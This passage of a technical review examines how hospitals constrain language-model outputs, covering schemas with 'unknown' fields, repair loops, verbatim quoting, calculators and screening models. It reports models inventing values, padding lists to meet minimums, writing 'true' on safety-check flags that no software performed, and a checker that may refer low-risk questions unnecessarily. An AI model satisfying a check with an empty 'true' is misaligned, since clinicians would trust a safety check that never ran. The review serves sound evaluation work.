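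GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2 percent of its prose answers, none of its forms with the option, and all of its forms without it. Ten of the 13 models, including GPT-5.5, invented a reaction every time on the form without the option. The other nine, all open models, had already invented one in 65 to 100 percent of their prose answers, so the form made less difference for them. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the form all 40 times. Its refusals were honest, but software that expects a form can't process them.

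The type of field also mattered. In a second test, about customer calls that nobody had transcribed, GPT-5.5 picked the customer's mood from a fixed list in all 20 trials. But it never invented the required quotation, and wrote "no quote available" instead. A fixed list leaves no room for such a disclaimer, so a clinical form is most at risk in fields such as smoking status when the only options are "current", "former" and "never".

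The list needs an "unknown" option, but models don't always choose it. Even with that option, the nine open models invented reactions in 60 to 100 percent of trials, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 58 percent.

The same Haiku model did much better in a clinical test. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, had it read 1,200 invented emergency notes and mark each finding as present, absent or unknown. It marked an undocumented finding as "absent" only about once in 45 cases. The difference is most likely because a post with thousands of likes suggests a reaction, whereas the emergency notes were deliberately written without indirect clues to undocumented findings. Real records are full of such clues, so a hospital should test its own form by deleting known values from a set of records and counting how often the model then writes "unknown".

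The prompt should also define "unknown". *sebis at CRF Filling 2026* (2026) does this in its prompt for filling in medical forms, where "unknown" means the text does not give enough information about the category.

### Present, null and missing

A field in a finished output can be in one of three states, which Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, a test of data extraction from long documents, define as follows. A present field contains a value. A null field is there but explicitly empty. A missing field doesn't appear in the output at all. Comparing the output with the record then shows what kind of error occurred:

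| The record contains | The model returns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| eGFR 27 | 27 | Correct |
| eGFR 27 | Null, or no field | Omission |
| eGFR 27 | 72 | Wrong value |
| No eGFR | Null | Correct |
| No eGFR | 60 | Hallucination |
| No eGFR | No field | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because the model may have looked for an eGFR and found none, or it may have skipped the question. A schema can remove this doubt by making the field required but allowing null, so that the model must include the field even when it has no value to report.

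Some fields need more than one kind of empty value. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer et al., 2026) converted 300,720 discharge summaries from a US hospital into tables, mostly with Gemini models. De-identification of the summaries had mistakenly redacted some clinical details. The schema for vital signs therefore accepts a number, null or "[REDACTED]", to distinguish a blood pressure that was never recorded from one that was redacted.

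Three doctors compared samples of the extractions with the notes. They made 13,744 judgements and recorded 231 omissions, 157 wrong attributes (such as a wrong dose), 42 changes of meaning and 14 fabrications. Omissions were about 16 times as common as fabrications, which fits the idea that models invent little when a form lets them leave fields empty. However, Schwethelm and colleagues didn't test a form that required every field to be filled in.

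The size of the form matters too. Ferguson and colleagues asked six leading models of 2025 to fill in a financial form with 369 fields, and none produced a valid output for any document. When the researchers switched on the providers' own schema enforcement, all three providers rejected a 31-field form for CVs. Newer models may do better, but dividing the work is an easy precaution. Schwethelm and colleagues split each summary into its sections and gave each section its own small schema.

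### "No" and "not documented"

A null eGFR is easy to interpret, but yes-or-no findings are harder. "No allergies" can mean that the patient denied having any or that nobody asked.

Vera Zúñiga measured what happens when software assumes that any finding missing from the note is normal. The test used six clinical scores, including HEART, which rates the risk in a patient with chest pain. A score of 0 to 3 means low risk and 4 to 6 means moderate risk. If the note supports 2 points but doesn't mention troponin, a blood marker of heart damage that can add up to 2 more, the true score is between 2 and 4. The patient could be in either group, so the software prompts the clinician for the troponin result. If the documented findings add up to 0, the score can't exceed 2. The patient is at low risk either way, and the software doesn't need the result.

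This method put 99.4 percent of patients in the right risk category. When the software counted missing findings as normal, the figure fell to 91.2 percent, and it put 8.5 percent of patients in a category that was too low. Vera Zúñiga had selected the cases so that half of the notes had too little information to determine the category, which makes the drop larger than it would be in an average set of such cases. But gaps are also common in real notes. Of 584 published case reports, only 52 percent contained enough information to determine the category, and for the HEART score only 13 percent did.

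The distinction matters clinically, but models don't draw it consistently. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema*, Murin (2026) wrote three prompts for the same form: one in prose, one that asked for evidence first, and one in the style of a questionnaire. The form had 17 flags, such as kidney injury or a palliative care consultation, each to be marked "yes", "no" or "not documented". A small and a large version of GPT-5.4 used each prompt to fill in the form for 1,500 discharge summaries.

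Murin compared the answers using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of notes on which two prompts give the same answer, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each gave its usual mix of answers at random. Suppose both prompts return "not documented" for 90 percent of notes and "yes" for 10 percent. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of notes. If they agree on 94 percent, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

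The median kappa was 0.69 for the small model and 0.68 for the large one. In a larger set of 6,500 notes, 68.6 percent of the small model's disagreements were between "no" and "not documented", and only 1.9 percent were between "yes" and "no". When Murin merged "no" and "not documented" afterwards, the median kappa on the 1,500 notes rose to 0.81 for the small model and 0.91 for the large one. Merging categories always removes some disagreement, but here it shows that the main difficulty was telling "no" from "not documented".

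A separate field recorded the main reason for admission, chosen from 47 categories. With the same prompt, the small and large models chose different reasons in 46 to 48 percent of notes, so a hospital that replaces its model should expect its data to shift even if it keeps the form and the prompt. Rewording the prompt changed the large model's choice in about one note in eight, and the small model's in 26 to 32 percent. Choices varied most between prompts for catch-all categories such as "other" and least for sharply defined ones such as pulmonary embolism.

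None of these figures measures accuracy, because Murin had no correct answers to compare with. If all three prompts led the model to give last year's eGFR of 48, the answers would agree perfectly and all be wrong. Low agreement may only mean that the note is ambiguous. Kappa shows whether a result depends on the wording of the prompt, and a hospital can calculate it without paying doctors to label records.

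Murin suggests merging "no" and "not documented" where the user of the data only needs to know about "yes". That is reasonable for counting palliative care consultations but would be dangerous for allergies, because a reader may take "not yes" to mean that the patient has none. For such fields, it is better to accept "no" only with a supporting quotation from the note. Vera Zúñiga's software changed any finding to "unknown" if its supporting quotation did not appear word for word in the note. With this check, a model's "no" for allergies would not be accepted just because the note doesn't mention them. Nobody has tested whether this would also make Murin's three prompts agree more often.

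### Lists with a minimum length

A schema can also require a minimum number of entries in a list to guard against omissions, but this can produce false entries. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) gave eight open models 558 documents with a known number of items, such as the medications in a case report or the requests in an email. One email contained a single request, but the schema required at least three. Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, another sentence from the email and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan".

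Without a stated minimum, 34.5 percent of lists were too long. The share rose to 55.4 percent when the prompt stated a minimum that the document couldn't meet, and to 90.1 percent when the decoder enforced it. With the minimum still enforced, allowing "N/A" as an entry lowered the share to 51.0 percent.

Most real schemas that require a minimum number of list items require one, as in "at least one allergy". For documents with no true item, enforcing this minimum raised the share of lists with a false entry from 34.9 to 82.4 percent. Here the "N/A" option removed this increase, with false entries in 30.0 percent of lists. A hospital can also leave out the minimum, allow an empty list and add a separate field with the values "none reported", "not documented" and "listed", so that an empty allergy list always comes with a reason.

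### Checking the form and sending it back

When an output breaks the schema, software can return it to the model with an explanation. Shen (2026), in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, tested this on 320 invented cases and three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, which gives 960 pairs of model and case. The loop works as follows:

1. The model receives the case, the schema and two examples, and writes an answer.
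2. A validator goes through the required fields. It checks that each one is there, has the right type, uses a permitted value, matches the pattern for its code and lies within the allowed range.
3. If the validator finds no errors, the software accepts the answer.
4. Otherwise the software writes a repair prompt that names the faulty fields and the rules they broke, and the same model writes the answer again.
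5. If the answer still fails after three repairs, the software records a failure. Shen proposes sending these cases to a person, but did not test that step.

The share of answers that complied with the schema rose from 89.0 to 99.0 percent. One or two repairs were enough in every successful case, and the third never helped. The loop adds few model calls, averaging 1.11 to 1.20 calls per case in total.

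Shen classifies 102 of the 106 faulty answers (96 percent) as errors of notation. For example, models wrote "BD" where the schema required "BID", both of which mean twice a day, or "CPT_74140" for the billing code 74140. A short table of equivalents can correct errors like these, so a hospital may not need a second model call. Schwethelm and colleagues also found that ordinary software corrected predictable mistakes more reliably than increasingly specific prompts did.

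Shen did not measure whether the answers were clinically correct. The validator checks only the pattern of a code, so it accepts a well-formed code that doesn't exist. The model also rewrites the whole answer during each repair, so it could change a correct dose. Software could prevent this by copying only the repaired fields into the original answer.

Sometimes an answer fails because the schema leaves out a valid option. One answer that never passed gave a dose in mg/kg/hour, a normal unit for an infusion, but the schema allowed only mg, ml, g, mcg and "units". If the model had switched to "mg", the answer would have passed with a different dose. *No More Mr. Nice Prompt* (Hein, 2026), an account of extracting data from kidney cancer reports, describes a simple remedy, which is to include "Other" in the list of permitted values and add a text field for whatever doesn't fit.

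The repair loop does harm when the document doesn't contain the information requested. When a model returned a list shorter than the minimum, Barali and Paudel sent it back with only the error message, as common software libraries do. The share of these lists with too many entries rose from 10.0 to 69.0 percent for Qwen3.5-9B and from 14.0 to 78.3 percent for the much larger Kimi K3. Many of the lists had been short because the document contained no more items. A repair loop should therefore fix only errors in notation and leave gaps in the record to a person.

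Error messages work better when they contain facts from the record. In Hein's example, a model tries to record that a patient stopped Keytruda, but the software has no start date for a drug of that name. The error message lists the patient's current drugs, including pembrolizumab, so the model can match the brand name Keytruda to it. Hein gives no error rates. He also points out that retries don't correct a model that has misread an ambiguous report.

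### Flags that can only be true

Shen's schema has two safety flags, one for an allergy check and one for a drug interaction check, and both must be "true". If a model writes "false", the validator reports a value outside the permitted list, and the repair prompt includes the rule that the model broke. The model can then pass by writing "true". Nothing in Shen's system carries out either check, so a "true" flag shows only that the model wrote the required word.

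Constrained decoding would produce the same result in one step, because a mask that permits only "true" guarantees that output, however much probability the model assigned to "false". The physician would see a confirmed allergy check on every prescription.

These flags also affect the 96 percent figure. A flag set to "false" falls into the same error category as "BD", and Shen doesn't report how many such flags there were. Some of the supposed notation errors that the loop "repaired" may have been flags that accurately recorded that nobody had checked for allergies.

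A hospital can avoid this by taking the flags out of the model's schema. The software that compares the prescription with the allergy list should write the entry itself, in a field that the model can't change. The entry should also record whether the check ran separately from what it found, because a single "true" doesn't distinguish the two. It could contain a status ("completed", "failed" or "not run"), any warnings, the time and the version of the drug database. The prescription waits unless the status is "completed". A patient with a penicillin allergy would then have a completed check with a warning, and a program crash could no longer be mistaken for a check that found no problems.

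### The metformin form

The same principles lead to a better form for the patient whose eGFR was 48 last year and 27 yesterday. Suppose the model works from last year's note, "eGFR 48, kidney function stable, continue metformin". With a form that contains only the action, it writes "continue", and neither software nor physician can tell why. Each further field makes another kind of error visible:

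| Field added | The model's entry | Error that the field exposes |
|---|---|---|
| eGFR value, or null | 48 | An action that contradicts the value, such as "continue" with 27 |
| Date of the test, or null | Last year's date | An outdated value, if the laboratory system has a newer one |
| Source line, copied exactly | "eGFR 48, kidney function stable, continue metformin" | A value that appears nowhere in the record |
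| Status: "found" or "unknown" | "found" | A record without any eGFR, which would otherwise invite an invented number |

In this case only the date reveals the mistake. The value of 48 fits the action, and the source line is genuine, so software will find it in the record. Barali and Paudel saw the same weakness in their padded lists, where 46.6 percent of the extra entries under a displayed minimum would have passed a check against the source document. The source line is still useful, because the model might copy the 48 and attach yesterday's date to it. Software can then look up which document the line comes from and compare the dates. For scanned letters, a position on the page serves the same purpose. A second benchmark also named *ExtractBench* (2026) requires the page and the exact area for every value.

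The model no longer has to choose the action. Ordinary software can read the value from the form, apply the thresholds of the US label and, for "unknown", propose a new blood test. Vera Zúñiga divided the work this way, with the model reading the note and software making the decision. The notes included traps such as superseded readings and values from an earlier visit. Even with a small model of 9 billion weights running on a laptop, the system chose the right category in 99.8 percent of cases. However, the notes were tidier than real ones, and a simulated clinician answered the software's questions.

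If the laboratory system already stores the eGFR as a number with a date, software can read it from there, so the model doesn't need to supply it. The form is most useful when the result exists only as text, such as in a letter from another hospital.

A model can also overlook the eGFR of 27 and wrongly write "unknown", an omission that the schema accepts. Before ordering a new test, the software should search the record for "eGFR" and related terms and show any matches to the physician.

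## Restricting the model to approved or quoted text

In the forms described so far, the model still writes what goes into each field. A hospital can be stricter and allow the model only to select, while ordinary software supplies the words the user reads. The model might select a passage from a guideline, a sentence from the patient's record or a message a pharmacist has approved. For doses and risk scores, it can select the inputs, and a coded rule calculates the result.

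### Quotations that bypass the model

In 2024 Matthew Yeung and colleagues at Invetech, a firm that designs medical devices, described a simple version called deterministic quoting. It changes ordinary retrieval, in which the model is free to rewrite the passages it receives, as follows:

1. The software gives each passage, usually about a paragraph long, a unique reference and includes it in the prompt.
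2. The model writes an answer that mixes its own comments with quotations, and labels each quotation with its reference.
3. The software discards the quoted text, because the model may have altered it, and keeps only the reference.
4. It looks up the reference in the original collection and shows the stored passage in a blue box. If the reference doesn't exist, the software treats the quotation as invalid.

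The blue box that displays quoted text can't contain invented wording, but the model still chooses the quotation and writes the comments around it. In a test of 60 cases, Invetech found no altered text in the boxes. Hallucinations outside the boxes fell from 12 percent of cases (about seven) with ordinary retrieval to 2 percent (about one). The quoted material was relevant in 92 percent of cases, up from 90 percent. Invetech ran this small test on its own method and has not published the data.

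Some models now copy accurately without the lookup. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 questions about four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told them to add an exact quotation after every claim. All the quotations from Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the guideline, apart from small differences in formatting, compared with 66.2 percent of those from GPT-4.1 mini.

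A bigger problem is that the quotations often don't fully support the claims they accompany. Claude Opus 5 attached an exact quotation to 98.0 percent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1 percent of them. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3 percent. In one answer, Opus recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, and the quotation supported the dose but not the week. Another language model judged whether the quotations supported the claims, and its judgments agreed well with those of two human annotators.

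Most of the details that the original quotations didn't support had support elsewhere in the same guideline sections. When Zhang and colleagues had a model search those sections for better quotations, the supported share for Opus rose to 85.1 percent. A physician who sees only the original quotation can't tell which details have support elsewhere. Deterministic quoting wouldn't help, because the model still writes the claims.

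### Line numbers instead of copied sentences

Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLLM*, removed the model's comments altogether, so that the answer consists only of guideline text. The model first picks one guideline from a list of topics. They then compared four ways of getting the answer out of it:

- **Copying.** The model writes out the relevant sentences word for word.
- **Line numbers.** Software numbers the lines of the guideline, the model returns only numbers such as "12-18", and software rebuilds the answer from those lines.
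- **Safety.** The model copies the smallest set of sentences that answers the question, and labels each one as an answer, a required detail or safety-critical.
- **Draft first.** The model answers from memory, as a junior doctor might. A second call then copies the guideline sentences that support, correct or add to this draft.

Only the line numbers guarantee exact wording. With the other three methods, the model still produces the text and could change it.

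The test used three sets of clinical guidelines. Acute-care guidelines from University College London Hospital (UCLH) averaged 746 words, and doctors wrote 96 questions about them. Cancer-care guidelines from the Somerset NHS Trust averaged 3,153 words, and clinicians wrote 50 questions. National guidelines from NICE averaged 5,224 words, and GPT-4o mini generated 500 questions, which human experts reviewed.

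The main measure below is term recall, the share of medical terms in the reference answer that also appear in the system's answer. The average answer length in words is in brackets.

| Guidelines and model | Copying | Line numbers | Safety | Draft first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLH, GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% (45) | 94.9% (109) | 81.7% (45) | 87.5% (118) |
| Somerset, GPT-OSS-120B | 51.9% (41) | 55.4% (147) | 49.7% (35) | 62.2% (223) |
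| NICE, DeepSeek-V3 | 90.4% (66) | 90.7% (223) | 91.3% (78) | 96.0% (147) |
| NICE, GPT-5 mini | 91.8% (69) | 94.4% (441) | 96.2% (91) | 97.2% (193) |
| NICE, Qwen3-235B | 84.7% (46) | 85.2% (225) | 82.7% (66) | 94.6% (96) |

Line numbers did best on the short UCLH guidelines, and drafting first did best on the longer documents. The Somerset scores are low for every method, most likely because clinicians wrote those reference answers in their own words. The UCLH reference answers are lines from the guidelines, which any method that reproduces the text can match.

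The comparison between copying and line numbers is uneven because the prompts differ. The published prompt for line numbers calls for the maximum number of relevant lines and for including a line when unsure, while the prompt for copying calls for the minimum. The answers built from line numbers were two to six times as long, so they would probably have contained more of the right terms regardless of method. Ive and colleagues also don't report how often the copied sentences differed from the guideline, which is the error that line numbers prevent. The longest answers, from GPT-5 mini on NICE questions, averaged 441 words, compared with 28 for the reference answers, and would be hard to use on a busy ward.

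Three clinicians then rated the answers that GPT-OSS-120B gave to the 96 UCLH questions:

| Clinicians' rating | Line numbers | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Very relevant | 69.8% | 85.4% |
| Relevant | 26.0% | 8.3% |
| Irrelevant | 4.2% | 6.2% |
| Length and content just right | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

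The "Safety" method left out something major in 16 of the 96 answers. When asked how to treat pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, it returned the main drugs but omitted the cardiology follow-up and the stomach-protecting medicine that the guideline prescribes with those drugs. Its prompt calls for the smallest set of sentences, which makes it harder to include every precaution.

The absence of major omissions with line numbers is encouraging, but it probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. Each answer received only one completeness label, and the raters presumably labeled the four irrelevant answers as having too much text, even though those answers can't have contained what the doctor needed. The raters were among the paper's authors, and they were unanimous on completeness for only 6 of the 12 questions they all rated. They did not rate the copied answers,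 so there is no expert comparison between copying and line numbers.

The test used only text, so the model did not receive information from flowcharts and tables. One answer about when a patient with a kidney stone can go home left out a criterion on the stone's size and position because that criterion referred to a table. The clinicians considered this a minor omission, but a list headed "all of the following" is risky when an item is missing.

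### Sentences from the record in a template

The same approach works for questions about a patient. In the 2025 ArchEHR-QA competition, systems had to answer questions about hospital stays from the patient's notes, in at most 75 words and with citations. *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovács, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) describes its entry, a "verbatim pipeline". A model first marks the relevant sentences in the notes. It then drafts a new template for each question, and software fills the slots with the marked sentences. Hospitals, by contrast, usually write their templates in advance.

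The system scored 42.01 out of 100, compared with 30.7 for the organisers' baseline, which used the larger model Llama 3.3 70B. The score averages 52.1 for choosing the right evidence and 31.9 for resemblance to the reference answers. Of the sentences the system cited, 48.1 percent were essential to the answer, and it found only 56.8 percent of all essential sentences. The baseline was more selective, in that 71.6 percent of the sentences it cited were essential, but it found only 21.9 percent of all essential sentences.

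Choosing the sentences doesn't require a large model. Kovács and colleagues also trained a small classifier on 58,000 artificial examples, and it scored almost the same (41.85). *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes the competition's 2026 edition, which made finding the smallest set of supporting sentences a separate task.

When an answer exceeded 75 words, a model shortened it, so the pipeline could no longer guarantee exact wording. A hospital can avoid this by not setting such a limit. Errors introduced by the model's template are harder to fix. In the paper's example, the template begins "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:" and three sentences from the notes follow. The first mentions a ruptured aneurysm, which was the reason for the operation. The third describes a surgical wound that is healing well apart from a small open area. Although every sentence is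 genuine, the template presents the wound's condition after the operation as a cause of it. A fixed heading such as "From the notes on this operation" would have avoided the mistake.

Quoted text can mislead even without a template. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had people check 1,600 summaries that 16 systems had assembled entirely from the text of news articles. They found problems in 30.3 percent of the summaries. The most common problem, in 15.4 percent, was a word such as "it" or "that" that didn't clearly refer to anything. False connections between pieces of text were rarer. One summary of an article about Mount Everest placed the deaths of more than 200 climbers directly before "to clean up the trash", which implied that they had died collecting litter.

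These were older systems, and news articles differ from clinical text, so the rates don't apply to hospitals, but the risk still does because guidelines depend heavily on headings. For example, the line "not recommended" in a metformin guideline may appear under a heading about starting the drug at an eGFR between 30 and 45. Without the heading, a physician could apply it to a patient already taking the drug. Software can reduce this risk by always displaying the heading with the selected lines.

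### Fixed messages

An assistant that answers patients can use messages clinicians wrote in advance. The model reads the patient's question and returns an identifier, such as "chest pain, call emergency services", and software sends the matching text. Constrained decoding can limit the model to valid identifiers. If a message needs a date or a test result, software can insert it from the patient's record.

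The hospital can review and translate every possible message before any patient sees it. It can change a message without retraining the model or retesting its prose, and it only has to log the message's identifier and version to establish later what the patient read. The same messages can serve as a fallback when another kind of answer fails a check.

The model can still choose the wrong message. A patient who describes chest pain as "someone sitting on me" may receive the approved advice for heartburn. Safety therefore depends on how well the model sorts the questions. The small models that Savage and colleagues trained still misjudged too many urgent messages to work as an emergency filter without human backup. The list of messages also needs a "none of these" option that passes the question to a person, though the small models in Lee's experiment often chose an option when none applied.

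Fixed messages also limit how helpful the assistant can be. The patient at UC San Diego who wanted to know how worried to be about several polyps would have received a general explanation of polyps.

### Calculators that a model fills in

When a model uses a calculator, it reads the patient's notes and supplies the inputs, and a program applies the formula. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit on 1,100 cases covering 55 calculators. GPT-5.5 first wrote a program for each calculator from rules it retrieved from the web. Each program had to pass a check on eight examples, with up to four rounds of repair. A small fine-tuned model, Qwen3-8B, then only had to extract the inputs from each note.

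This system got 86.7 percent of the results right, compared with 69.5 percent for the same small model fine-tuned to give the result directly. When GPT-5.5 wrote the programs without retrieving the rules or repairing its mistakes, accuracy was 73.3 percent, so moving the arithmetic into code helped little unless the code contained the right rule.

Of the 146 remaining errors, 80 came from the extracted inputs and 66 from the programs. The model extracted 97.5 percent of individual inputs correctly, but a calculator needs about six of them on average, and one wrong input can make the result wrong.

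One input error affected the HEART score for chest pain. The patient had diabetes and high blood pressure and took atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. The model didn't infer that he had high cholesterol, so the program counted two risk factors instead of three and returned a score of 4 instead of 5. Both scores mean moderate risk, so the error would not have changed the patient's category. Whether the model was wrong is also debatable, since Vera Zúñiga accepted "unknown" in a similar test where the only evidence of a condition was a medication.

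A program error in a steroid conversion was more dangerous. The program checked the drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Since the longer name contains the shorter one, it treated hydrocortisone as cortisone and returned 4.89 mg of dexamethasone instead of 6.03 mg. An error like this affects every patient on the drug, but a programmer can find the faulty line and correct it for all of them.

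Even correct programs can disagree. The Cockcroft-Gault formula estimates how well the kidneys clear creatinine, in millilitres per minute, and helps to set the doses of some drugs. For men it is

(140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

with weight in kilograms and creatinine in milligrams per decilitre. One of the test patients is an 87-year-old man who weighs 48 kg and has a creatinine of 1.4. The formula gives 53 × 48 / 100.8, or 25.2. With the ideal weight for his height, 59.6 kg, it would give 31.3. If a drug has a limit of 30, the choice of weight decides whether he may take it. When Vera Zúñiga fed a benchmark's own inputs into a separately written version of this calculator, only 51 percent of the results matched the benchmark's, because the two used different rules for choosing the weight. A hospital has to settle such questions itself before it approves a calculator.

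The cases in the study by Zhong and colleagues stated which calculation to perform. Real requests are often vaguer. *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 118 tasks, such as assessing a patient's risk, without naming a calculator. The models had to find the data in a hospital database and could search the web and run code. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, chose 66.7 percent of the required calculators and got 33.9 percent of the numerical results right. GPT-5 ran code to do the arithmetic an average of only 0.06 times per task. Newer models probably do better, but a hospital can avoid the problem by having its software start the metformin calculator whenever a physician renews the drug.

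Models can also help write the calculators. *AgentMD* describes more than 2,000 calculators that a model programmed from the abstracts of medical papers. In a sample of 100, the programs passed 91.6 percent of their tests, which is impressive for automatic work but too low to use them without review.

A strong model may not need a fixed calculator to be accurate. Zhong and colleagues cite a score of 86.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it wrote and ran its own code for each case. Their own system scored almost the same with a much smaller model reading the notes. Vera Zúñiga compared fixed code with an agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 that decided what to ask and when to answer. Both put over 99 percent of patients in the right risk category when a simulated clinician answered every question reliably. When the clinician sometimes gave wrong answers or none, the fixed code was right in 87.0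 percent of cases and the agent in 83.5 percent. The agent also answered before it had enough information in 2.7 percent of cases, which the code never did. On untidy notes, the agent scored 99.8 percent, slightly better than the 98.6 percent for fixed code with a small model reading the notes. A stronger argument for fixed code than accuracy is that a pharmacist can read the rule and test it in advance.

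### The claim to eliminate hallucination

Ive and colleagues say that line selection eliminates hallucination. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) call their system for answering questions from research papers "hallucination-free". Such claims are correct about the wording as long as the lookup works and no model rewrites the text afterwards.

A model that can only quote may still choose the wrong text. In *ACL-Verbatim*, the best method for selecting passages had an F1 score of 53.6 out of 100 against the choices of human experts, and the best language model scored 48.7. An exact quote from the wrong guideline can still be a hallucination, because the right source doesn't support it.

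*SafeLLM* makes this kind of error more likely because its prompt requires the model to choose the closest guideline even when none fits. A doctor who asks about a condition without a guideline may therefore receive official text about a different condition. Letting the model return nothing would be safer.

A model can quote an outdated guideline as easily as the current one. Invetech warns that a collection may contain several revisions of the same document. If the model cites a document only by title, the software could display a different revision from the one the model read, so the citation should include the version and date.

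Exact quotations could also make such errors harder to notice. Zhang and colleagues point out that readers often take a citation as proof, and a passage in official wording gives them even less reason to check further.

### Metformin: the right rule for the wrong number

A metformin calculator needs only a few lines of code to apply the limits on the US label. A pharmacist can test values on either side of each limit to check that the calculator applies them correctly.

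If a patient's eGFR was 48 last year but 27 yesterday, the model might extract the older value. The calculator would then return "continue", which is correct for 48, and the software could add an approved message and an exact quotation from the current label. Everything on the screen would be genuine, but the patient would stay on a drug that the same label contraindicates at an eGFR of 27. The calculator can't detect the error because it receives a number without a date.

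Two errors can also cancel out. If the collection still contains the stricter European criteria of 2001, a system that quotes guidelines might apply the old rule to the old eGFR value and advise stopping metformin. That advice would be right for this patient, and a test that scored only the final action would count it as correct. The same system would wrongly advise stopping metformin for a patient whose current eGFR is 48.

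## Checking the answer before it is released

Approved texts and calculators suit questions that a hospital can foresee. For other questions, the model writes its own answer, and software can check each draft before the user sees it. Depending on the result, the software releases the draft, returns it for revision, replaces it with fixed text or passes the case to a person. The schema repair loop works this way for formatting errors.

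The check can be a validator, which applies fixed rules, or a checking model, which judges meaning. A checking model can recognise "you could probably skip tonight's tablet" as treatment advice, but it can be wrong, and unlike a validator it isn't fully consistent. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) had checking models read the same clinical notes three times and found that the verdict on a note stayed the same 93.2 percent of the time.

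### Screening messages for medical advice

Google's g-AMIE interviews patients by text before a physician decides on diagnosis and treatment. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) instructed g-AMIE's dialogue model not to give individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient. They judged this instruction insufficient because worried patients press for a diagnosis and a model trained to be helpful may give one.

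A second model screens every message before the patient sees it. Its prompt contains a detailed definition of individual advice and many examples, and the researchers refined the prompt on dialogues that medical students had labelled. If the screening model finds advice, it rewrites the message, making at most three attempts per turn to limit the delay. After the interview, the system writes a note and a draft message with a proposed diagnosis and next steps. A physician edits these and either releases the message or arranges a follow-up.

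In the trial, actors played each of 60 patients three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold advice. Independent physicians rated the transcripts and found no individual advice in 90.0 percent of g-AMIE's consultations, 91.7 percent of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants', and 71.7 percent of the primary care physicians'.

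g-AMIE still gave advice in six of its 60 consultations. The raters classed none of it as "definitely" advice, but they found definite advice in 15 percent of the physicians' consultations. In one borderline case, g-AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings.

Only one person rated each case, and it is hard to decide what counts as advice. When three raters labelled older dialogues for the same purpose, they agreed 80 percent of the time. The comparison also favors g-AMIE, because physicians are used to giving advice and had no training in withholding it. The trial didn't test g-AMIE without the screening model, so its results can't be used to determine how much the screening added to the instruction.

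The physician's final check was only partly effective. Physicians accepted 93.3 percent of g-AMIE's messages, with or without edits. They consistently corrected invented details, but independent raters found no significant improvement in diagnoses or treatment plans after the edits, and in 21.7 percent of scenarios the edits made the diagnosis worse. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that editors and raters may have had different uses of the note in mind. The review took about 40 percent less time than a full text consultation in an earlier study.

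### Two risk scores and a revision loop

*CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for patients' questions that acts before and after the model writes. A small model called the controller first sorts the question by type of risk, asks about missing facts such as pregnancy, and adds instructions such as "do not prescribe" to the prompt. GPT-4o-mini then writes a draft.

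Two checking models, both based on Llama-3.1-8B, score the draft from 1 to 5, one for the clinical risk of following the answer and the other for the risk of hallucination. The software releases the draft only if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise it returns the draft with the objections, up to three times. If the draft still fails, the software replaces it with a message that refers the patient to a professional.

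The paper's most striking result is that safety violations fell from 19.7 to 2.8 percent on 466 deliberately difficult questions. However, this compares GPT-4o-mini with and without the controller's instructions, so it measures the effect of a better prompt, not of the release check. Requests for prescriptions remained the weak point, with violations falling from 57.7 to 11.3 percent of answers. Nasarian and colleagues say they used "structured criteria" to count violations, but they don't say who or what applied them, and they mention no clinicians among the judges.

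The release check rarely acted. On the same 466 questions, the full system sent about one answer back for revision and blocked six. A violation rate of 2.8 percent corresponds to 13 answers, so if the answers were similar in both tests, the check missed about half of the violations. The reported 98.7 percent of "deployable" answers is the share that the system's own checking models approved, so it doesn't show how many violations the check missed. In a separate test, the hallucination score ranked a false answer as riskier than a true one 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

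In another experiment, when the researchers removed the hallucination score, the share of answers with a high hallucination risk rose from 0.5 to 42.0 percent. This seems to favour the check, but the full system had revised only 0.5 percent of answers in that experiment and blocked another 0.5 percent. These are far too few to explain the difference, and the paper doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

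The whole process takes about 13.8 seconds per question, which is slow for a chat. It also makes the assistant more cautious. The share of unsafe requests that the assistant properly declined rose from 82.4 to 98.9 percent, but Nasarian and colleagues acknowledge that it may refer low-risk questions to a professional unnecessarily. They did not measure how often this happens.

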